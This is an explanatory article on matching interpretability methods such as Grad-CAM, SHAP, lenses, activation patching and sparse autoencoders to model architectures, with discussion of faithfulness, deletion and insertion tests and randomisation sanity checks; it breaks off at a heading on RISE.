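# Choosing an interpretability method according to model architecture, training data and task

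## Kinds of model, kinds of method and what each method needs

Interpretability studies what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it gives a particular output. Some methods highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's decision. Others overwrite numbers inside a language model and record how the answer changes. Many methods were each developed for one architecture, which is the fixed plan of which operations a model applies, in what order, and how they connect. A method can run without an error message on an architecture it does not fit and still return misleading numbers.

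A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, for example, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. To test directly how much one expert matters to the model's preference for answer A over answer B, an analyst can replace that expert with another, run the model again and see how the difference between the two answers' scores changes. A common shortcut is to estimate this change from the derivative of the score difference at the model's current state. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut can fail because replacing an expert changes the input to later layers, which may then choose different experts. The score difference can jump when they switch, and the derivative doesn't capture that jump. When Xu and colleagues made the later layers keep their original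 experts, the derivative-based predictions became almost exact, which indicates that switching is a major source of the error.

### How the models compute

A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests on its input variables (elements of the input, such as table columns, pixels or word pieces) until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Tree ensembles combine many trees. Random forests average the trees' predictions, and gradient-boosted trees add them up. *TREX* (2020) gives an example with two boosted trees and three input variables, in which the case (1, 0, 0) gets 5 from one tree and 3.8 from the other, for a prediction of 8.8. A tiny change to a numerical variable usually leaves the case in the same leaves and the prediction unchanged, while a change that crosses a threshold makes the prediction jump, so these models have no useful derivative. Tree-based models are widely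 used for tabular data, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) lists finance, medicine and supply chains among the fields that rely on them.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, slide small filters across the picture, applying the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each position. Pooling layers shrink the grids by merging neighbouring values, and later filters take the earlier maps as input. In the image classifier AlexNet, early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally. The maps roughly keep the layout of the picture, so an analyst can enlarge one and lay it over the original.

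The transformer underlies most current language models. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. Attention modules move information between positions: at each position they compute weights over the tokens available to it and bring in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of module add their output to what is already there. If h_l stands for the vectors after l modules and F_l for the module that comes next, then

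$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

This running vector at each position is the residual stream. By the equation, the final vector equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the modules have added to it. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) builds on the sum to divide a predicted word's score among the input tokens. The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step inside the model, which Barez and colleagues treat as approximately linear once the input is fixed. ResNet image classifiers also have additive updates, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applies one theoretical argument to every network with such residual connections.

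A standard transformer stores a separate entry for each earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent network instead has a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that it updates at each token. State-space models such as Mamba also have a recurrent state, with an update rule derived from the mathematics of dynamical systems. RWKV, another recent recurrent design, uses a recurrence based on linear attention. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that a model with this compact memory no longer holds individual past tokens as entries it can look up. Hybrid models contain both kinds of memory. Jamba has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, while Hymba runs attention and state-space components in parallel within the same layer.

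MoE models replace an MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token, picks a few and adds up their weighted outputs. Xu and colleagues tested two MoE models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, which pick eight experts per routed layer from pools of 256 and 128 respectively. An expert that isn't picked adds nothing to the output. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows by derivation that the derivative for that expert's router score is exactly zero when the set of picked experts is held fixed.

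Diffusion language models do not generate text from left to right. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) describes the masked variety, which learns to predict randomly hidden tokens during training. To generate text, the model starts from a sequence of mask symbols, predicts every masked position at once, keeps some of its predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. Attention runs in both directions, so each prediction can use tokens that come later in the sequence. Accounts differ on whether the model can revise a token it has kept. *SAID* (2026) lists revision across steps as a natural strength of diffusion, but the plain masked procedure does not change kept tokens.

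Graph networks handle data made of nodes and edges, such as atoms and the bonds between them. Each layer updates every node's vector by combining it with its neighbours' vectors, often through their sum or average, so after three layers a node's vector depends on nodes up to three edges away. Edges are therefore both part of the input and the paths along which the model passes information.

### What the methods do

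Attribution to inputs gives each input variable a score for its contribution to an output. The scores can be shown as a heat map over an image or text. Gradient methods compute the scores from derivatives, and *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) explains how the common ones differ. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad accumulate gradients over many modified copies of the input. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at internal feature maps to weight those maps for one class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT instead pass the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules.

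Masking methods need no derivatives. They hide or replace parts of the input, query the model again, and assign importance to the parts whose absence changes the output. SHAP does this by averaging a variable's effect over many combinations of present and absent variables. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short linear formula, that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complicated model and interprets in its place. LIME fits a surrogate to the model's outputs near a single case. A counterfactual explanation is a data point rather than a set of scores. It is similar to the original case but changes the prediction, say from "refuse the loan" to "grant it".

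The remaining families look inside the model, at its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Researchers who study them use the word "feature" for something the model represents through those numbers, such as "this text is French". (Statisticians often use the same word for a column of a table, which is an input variable.)

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. If a probe recovers a noun's grammatical number from layer 10, that layer contains the information. The model may not use it, so Barez and colleagues class ordinary probing as correlational evidence unless an intervention backs it up.

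Lenses turn a model's intermediate states into provisional next-word predictions. The logit lens does this by decoding the residual stream partway through the network as if it were at the final layer. It works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that on BLOOM 560M, a small language model, the logit lens gave very high probability to the input token itself at many layers. The tuned lens corrects this by fitting one affine map (a matrix and an offset) per layer so that the decoded prediction resembles the final one. Both lenses depend on layers that refine a shared vector step by step, which *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) calls iterative inference.

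Activation patching is an experiment in which an analyst runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Testing thousands of components this way takes thousands of runs, so attribution patching estimates the results from gradients. Researchers combine many such tests to identify a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

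A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry corresponds to one intelligible feature. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, such as how often it refuses requests. Steering is often used for practical control, but it also tests an interpretation. If a direction represents refusal, adding a vector along it should change how often the model refuses.

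### Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

A model-agnostic method works on any model because it uses only pairs of inputs and outputs. A model-specific method relies on something that only one class of models has. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, makes this distinction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same one but calls the two kinds black-box and white-box, and it classes LRP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM as white-box.

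Not all model-specific methods use gradients. TreeSHAP follows the branches of a tree ensemble and computes exact SHAP scores in time polynomial in the size of the trees, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. Users still have to choose between two versions, one that takes its averages from the splits in the trained trees and one that takes them from a reference sample. The two versions give different scores whenever input variables are correlated.

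Researchers disagree on whether query-only methods deserve more trust than methods that use a model's internals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* warns that a query-only method can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect how the model works. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency*, which itself proposes a query-only method, suggests the opposite, citing experiments in which some gradient methods gave heat maps nearly independent of the classifier's weights, and others in which attackers manipulated a heat map without regard to the classifier's output. Both criticisms can be right, since a method can misrepresent how a model gets from input to output whether or not it has access to the internals. The boundary between the two groups is also not firm, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) estimates gradient-like attributions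 for images from queries alone.

In practice, access to the model often determines the choice of method before other factors are considered. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as sampling probabilities) and white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune). It also describes de facto white-box access, in which an outside auditor can run any process on the model, including gradient-based attacks and mechanistic interpretability, but cannot copy its parameters. Someone who uses a commercial model through an interface that returns only text is limited to masking, surrogates and counterfactuals.

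Interpretability methods also need data. Some need labelled examples, and others need a reference sample, meaning the data on which an analyst fits a tool or reads its output.

| Method family | Needs from the model | Needs in data, beyond the case at hand | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (SHAP by sampling) | Queries only | A reference sample or another source of replacement values | A score per input variable |
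| Local surrogate (LIME) | Queries only | Variations on the case | A simple model to read |
| Counterfactual | Queries are enough | Often a sample of realistic cases | An altered case with a different prediction |
| TreeSHAP | Tree structure and leaf values | None, or a reference sample, depending on the version | A score per input variable |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients with respect to the input | None for a plain gradient; a baseline input for integrated gradients | A score per input variable |
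| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations at a feature map | None | A coarse heat map for one class |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | Weights, activations and the layer plan | A baseline input for DeepLIFT | A score per input variable |
| Probe | Activations | Labelled examples | How well a property can be read at a given place |
| Logit lens | Activations and output weights | None | A provisional prediction at each layer |
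| Tuned lens | Activations and output weights | A reference sample of text, without labels | A provisional prediction at each layer |
| Activation patching | Activations, with permission to overwrite them | A second, contrasting input | The change in output per component |
| Attribution patching | Activations and gradients | A second, contrasting input | An estimate of that change |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A large reference sample, without labels | A dictionary of candidate features and their strength on each input |
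| Steering | Permission to add to activations | Usually labelled or contrasting examples, to find the vector | Changed behaviour |

The table lists minimum requirements, and a method can still fail when they are met. For example, an MoE model provides every gradient that attribution patching needs, but the estimates still miss a change in which experts the model uses. Methods also differ in the resources they need. Behavioural tests require little more than running the model and comparing outputs, whereas Barez and colleagues report that mechanistic work, which examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them, requires computing power, researcher time and complex experiments, and slows iteration.

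### The transformer origin of current tools

Barez and colleagues write that researchers developed and evaluated the mechanistic methods in their survey "predominantly in transformer-based autoregressive language models", which produce text one token at a time. Circuit analysis is a partial exception, since it began with the convolutional image classifier InceptionV1. But many of the later techniques for extracting features, editing models and finding circuits were designed around residual streams, MLPs and attention.

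The survey also lists open problems for other architectures. For state-space and recurrent models, it is unclear how to trace a cause through successive updates of the state. For diffusion language models, the first difficulty is choosing which output to study. Many studies treat the next token as the sign of a behaviour, such as a "yes" or "no" after a harmful request, but a diffusion model fills several positions at once. Besides expert switching, MoE models pose a combinatorial problem, because the number of possible routes through the experts enlarges the search for circuits.

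Tan and colleagues compiled 59 release records from 14 major model lineages, up to September 2026, and found that designs remain varied, with growing use of hybrids that assign different mechanisms to different layers. They chose the records by judgement and did not weight them by market share, so the inventory shows the variety of designs, not how widely each is used. They separately compared 11 high-performing open-weight models and found that explicit retrieval of past tokens remains important. Tools made for attention will therefore still be useful, though in a hybrid they apply to only some layers.

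Early results on how well the tools carry over to non-transformer models are mixed. Researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, model editing and circuit evaluations to models such as RWKV and Mamba with varying success, according to Barez and colleagues. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer, and found a near-complete match between their features. It concludes that circuit analysis and steering are likely to transfer, with exceptions for features tied to document structure, sequence boundaries and formatting. The paper acknowledges that Pythia's dictionary was larger than Mamba's, which gave each Mamba feature more candidates to match and may have inflated the agreement. Even if the features matched perfectly, two models can store the same features in different places, so using an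 intervention designed for a residual stream on another architecture would still require locating the features there.

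## What it means for a method to suit a model

A method suits a model when its explanations of that model are correct. People can easily judge whether a heat map looks sensible, but they rarely have an independent record of what drove the prediction to check it against. Researchers therefore need precise definitions of a good explanation and tests that don't depend on how the explanation looks.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

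Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output, as measured by a specified test. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Stability is how little the explanation varies after a specified change, such as adding faint noise to the input or training the model for another round.

A method can be faithful, stable or plausible without being the other two, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, and further training leads it to use fences instead, with no change in accuracy. One method marks the grass before the training and the fences afterwards. It is faithful both times, but it isn't stable, and a person who expects to see the cow marked will not find it plausible. Another method marks the cow's head before the training and its legs afterwards. Both results look plausible, but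 the method is neither faithful nor stable. A third method marks the top left corner of every picture, so it is stable but neither faithful nor plausible.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes a framework from researchers affiliated with the US Food and Drug Administration. The framework distinguishes the same properties under slightly different names and adds usefulness, the effect of an explanation on a clinician's performance.

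Comparisons with human annotations measure plausibility. In the pointing game, for instance, a heat map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue in *RISE* that such a test can penalise a correct explanation. If a classifier labels an image "car" because of the road in it, a heat map that highlights the road explains the classifier correctly but misses the box.

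### Why quality belongs to a combination

The argument that no method is good or bad independently of where someone uses it has four premises.

1. An explanation is a measurement. A method takes a model and an input and returns numbers that should describe how the model behaves.
2. Every measurement rests on assumptions. Masking assumes that a blacked-out pixel counts as missing. A gradient method assumes that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of a larger one.
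3. Whether an assumption holds depends on the model and its data. Expert switching, for example, broke the gradient estimate in the MoE models that Xu and colleagues tested.
4. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. The evidence for it comes from a test, and the test has assumptions of its own.

If these are right, a claim such as "Grad-CAM is faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the model and the test. Elangovan and Ting compare calling a method stable without qualification to reporting statistical significance without naming the statistical test.

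A method that ignores the model will be unfaithful whichever model it runs on, and some methods come close to this in the randomisation tests below. But a good result on one model does not generalise in the same way. In the pointing game, for example, the rankings differ between two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. RISE, the masking method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, came first on VGG16 with a hit rate of 87.3%, against 80.0% for the runner-up. On ResNet50, the CAM method came first with 90.6%, against 88.9% for RISE. CAM has no score for VGG16 because it works only on networks without fully connected layers.

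### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two automatic tests that need no human annotation. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Record the model's probability for the chosen class on the original image.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, such as black, and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

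If f is the probability, x_0 the original image and x_k the image after k of n steps, the area is approximately

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{k-1})+f(x_k)}{2}$$

Suppose an image is divided into four patches, which are removed in the order a map ranks them, highest first. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 under one map's ranking, the area under the curve is 0.225. If another map's ranking gives 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.575. The first map scores better because removing its highest-ranked patches lowers the probability sooner. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

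With ResNet50 on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. The order was the same on VGG16. However, RISE builds its map by dimming random parts of the image towards black and averaging the masks, each weighted by the class probability the model gives the dimmed image. The deletion test also blacks out pixels, so a model's odd reactions to black regions can affect both the map and its score.

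The replacement value affects the result in other ways. Petsiuk and colleagues note that pixels restored on a plain background may happen to form an oval, which a classifier could take for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. They don't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The two tests also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards maps that sharply pick out a few decisive regions, while insertion rewards more spread-out maps that include secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to a real image, whereas insertion begins far from one. Its own method does best on deletion. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found that the two tests disagreed on 100 ImageNet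 images. A version of LRP had the best deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE, but its insertion score was only 0.28, below LIME at 0.34 and RISE at 0.50. The averages are rough because scores varied widely between images, but the two tests put different methods first.

Neither test requires an image or a class. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends both to models that predict a quantity.

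### Randomisation tests for heat maps

A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The analyst computes a heat map for a trained model, replaces the model's weights with random numbers, computes the map again and compares the two maps. If they look alike, the map cannot show what the model learned in training.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to the heat-map methods of the time (heat maps of this kind are also called saliency maps). Their largest model was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages from output to input. They also used small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. They compared maps using measures that included the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without the scores' signs.

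When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights, its plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave practically the same map however much of the model they randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. This held for every architecture and dataset they tried. Both guided methods produced maps that resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

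With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happens because integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline. For a linear model f(x) = w·x and a baseline of zero, the plain gradient is w, while integrated gradients gives each input variable the score w_i x_i. With random weights, the gradient map is noise, but the integrated-gradients map is a noisy copy of the picture, which a person could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

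The architecture can also make edges appear in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network that applies a single random 3×3 filter and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions are active. Pixels inside a uniform region have the same pattern of active positions and therefore the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

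In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Integrated gradients changed mainly in sign and still showed the shape of the digit, and Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. They give a medical example in which an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone randomises the diagnoses in the training data. Such an explanation cannot have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

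Later work broadly agreed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP also preserves a bird's outline after several blocks of weights are randomised, and proposed a modified version that removes much of the outline. In the image tests of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the output of every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, changed when the weights were randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. It isn't sufficient, since a program that output new random noise each time would also pass.

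### Randomisation tests for sparse autoencoders

Researchers often judge SAEs by automated interpretability scores. A language model describes what each dictionary entry responds to, and the score measures how well that description predicts where the entry is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the transformer having learned anything.

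They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. For each size, they compared the trained model with three untrained or randomised versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance, throughout the model in one and everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) in the other. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

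Heap and colleagues sampled 100 dictionary entries from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each entry, then used it to tell texts with correctly marked tokens from texts with wrongly marked ones. A score of 0.5 on this task is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results on the two models where they tried it. The randomised versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores did separate trained from random models. The same kind of score may therefore be informative for some models but not others.

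This result need not condemn SAEs, because a random network preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of underlying features, x = Dz + ε, where most entries of z are zero and ε is noise. After multiplication by any matrix W it becomes

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

which is still a sparse combination, governed by the same z. An SAE that finds this structure is describing the activations correctly, even though the structure came from language and not from training. The control supports this reading, since its scores collapsed once tokens had no consistent vectors. Random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a random two-layer network made its outputs almost equally easy to describe sparsely whether or not the inputs had been sparse. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

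The objection supports using an SAE to describe activations, but not inferring from a high score that the model has learned a concept, which is what many users of SAEs want to do. One entry from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. One from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens, and found a difference that the average score did not show. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some entries responded to many tokens yet still matched their descriptions well. In randomised models the spread stayed low, and entries with a wider spread tended to match their descriptions worse.

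In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided the objection by using a trained language model and randomising part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which dictionary entries are active, and a decoder, which holds each entry's direction. They fixed the encoder at random values in one baseline and the decoder in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder change but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

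They trained all versions on 500 million tokens, mainly using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries for that layer had 73,728 entries. The table shows averages over three runs for one common SAE design. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant entry predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language spoken there.

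| SAE version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. As the table shows, the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline keeps up on every measure. Across all the models, layers and designs tested for significance, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so the baselines are more fairly described as close to trained SAEs than as equal to them.

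The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a direction that training chooses. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which cuts that component to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64. Small adjustments seem to be enough for most of the score. With no adjustment allowed, the editing score dropped to 0.55, so the learned directions do matter for editing. The probing result is more damaging to the measure, since random directions came within 0.03 of trained ones. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

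### Planted mechanisms

Deletion and randomisation tests give indirect evidence, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model or dataset around a known rule, called a planted mechanism. They then run the method without giving it the rule and compare its output with the rule. In the simplest case, the model is a formula such as f(x) = 3x₁ that ignores a second variable, x₂, so an attribution method that gives x₂ any credit is wrong.

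Korznikov and colleagues did this for SAEs on a larger scale. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, which is more realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

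Success on such tests may not carry over to real models. TopK, for example, lost its advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions came about as close to its trained version as the other designs' frozen versions came to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's earlier success to the simplicity of the artificial data. Failure on that data is easier to interpret, because they left out correlations between features and expect a more realistic version to be harder. A design that fails the easy version therefore gives little reason for confidence elsewhere.

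A compromise is to use a real model on a task that researchers already understand well. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tests GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that solve this task. Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary from labels for the two names and their order, and confirmed that it could reconstruct, control and explain the relevant activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained without labels also found interpretable features but gave less control over the model's answer. Nobody planted known features in GPT-2 Small, so the quality of the reference dictionary depends on the choice of labels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE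 organised around other useful concepts might score badly. To reduce this risk, their control test does not require the SAE's features to match the labels.

### Stability under two heat-map methods

Elangovan and Ting show that a model's apparent stability can depend on the method used to measure it. They trained three convolutional networks, DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They computed heat maps before and after fine-tuning the networks' earlier layers, using LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. They included only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after this fine-tuning.

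For each image, they kept the pixels that scored above 0.2 before and after fine-tuning, then divided the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. A score of 1 means fine-tuning left the marked region unchanged. Each number below therefore compares a network with its own earlier version under one method, not one method's maps with the other's.

| Network | Overlap under LayerCAM | Overlap under Grad-CAM++ |
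|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 ranks last under both. Switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ barely changes DenseNet201's stability score but lowers InceptionV3's by 17%, and by 44% on COVID-19 images (from 0.720 to 0.404). All three networks had nearly perfect and almost equal classification scores after fine-tuning, so accuracy did not indicate the difference in stability.

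These numbers don't show which method was right about InceptionV3. Fine-tuning changed the network, so a map that moved, like the one that moved from grass to fences, may reflect a real change in what the network uses. Overlap also depends on how much of the image the maps cover, because two large regions share more area by chance than two small ones.

Elangovan and Ting partly agree with the view that different methods measure different things, so that disagreement between them is normal and even informative. They take this as a further reason to name the method in any claim about stability. They also recommend that papers report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and that developers choose networks like DenseNet201 when explanations matter. They hypothesize that DenseNet201's maps stay consistent because its dense connections feed every layer's output to all later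 layers. The recommendation to choose DenseNet201 goes further than the evidence, which covers two related methods and one medical task. Two methods can also agree on how much a network's maps changed without either method's maps being faithful.

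## Heat maps from feature maps and from attention weights

Grad-CAM computes heat maps from grids of activations inside a model, while attention rollout computes them from attention weights. Whether either map explains a prediction depends on whether the evidence for that prediction passed through the activations or weights it was computed from.

A typical convolutional classifier ends with one small feature map per channel. It averages each map over all positions and feeds the averages to a linear classifier, so every position contributes directly to the class score. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a token and adds a classification token that belongs to no patch. Attention carries information from the patches to this token over many layers, and the classifier uses only the token's final vector. The Swin transformer applies attention within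 small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so it ends with a grid of activations, which it averages much as a convolutional network does.

### Grad-CAM

Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at row i and column j of the last grid, and let Z be the number of positions. If the network averages each channel and applies weights w_k^c for class c, the class score is (leaving out a constant)

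$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the contribution of one position. Networks with more layers after the grid have no single weight per channel, so Grad-CAM uses the derivative of the class score, averaged over positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\right)$$

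Grad-CAM then enlarges L^c to the size of the image. In the simple network above, the derivative equals w_k^c/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM recovers the exact contributions, except for the negative ones, which it sets to zero. Suppose a 2×2 grid has two channels with weights 1 and −0.5. The first channel has an activation of 4 in the top left corner, the second has 4 in the bottom right, and all other activations are zero. The top left then contributes 1 and the bottom right −0.5, for a class score of 0.5. Grad-CAM shows only the top left corner, so a viewer would not learn that the bottom right lowered the class score.

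Grad-CAM needs a spatial grid because it applies one weight per channel at every position and assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the image. The grid also limits the detail in the heat map. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet-50 with images of 448×448 pixels. The final feature map was 14×14, so each cell corresponded to 32×32 pixels.

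An analyst can also arrange a ViT's patch tokens into a grid for Grad-CAM, but the choice of layer matters. After the last attention step, the patch vectors can no longer affect the classification token, so the derivative of the class score with respect to every patch vector is zero and the map is blank.

### Attention rollout

In a transformer layer, row i of the attention matrix lists how much weight position i gives to every position, and each row sums to 1. Attention rollout combines these matrices across layers in three steps:

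1. Average the matrices of all attention heads in layer l to get Ā^(l).
2. Mix in the identity matrix I, to represent the residual connection that carries each token's own vector forward: Â^(l) = 0.5 Ā^(l) + 0.5 I.
3. Multiply across layers: R^(l) = Â^(l) R^(l−1), starting from R^(0) = I.

The classification token's row in the final matrix contains one score per image patch, and the analyst arranges these scores into a heat map.

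Multiplying the attention matrices across layers accounts for patches that influence the classification token indirectly, through other patches. Suppose that in layer 1 the classification token attends only to itself and patch 2 attends only to patch 1, and that in layer 2 the classification token attends only to patch 2. After layer 1, patch 2's vector counts as half patch 1 and half patch 2. After layer 2, the classification token's vector counts as half itself, a quarter patch 1 and a quarter patch 2. The last layer's attention weights alone would give patch 1 a score of zero.

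Rollout leaves out much of the model's computation. It uses the attention weights but not the vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a vector close to zero transfers almost nothing. It also omits the MLPs, weights all heads equally and fixes the share of the residual connection at one half, whatever the real proportion is. It does not use the class score, so it gives the same map for "cat" and "dog" and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

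Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a class-specific alternative in 2021. It weights each attention matrix by relevance scores and by the gradient of the class score, keeps only the positive part, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

### RISE

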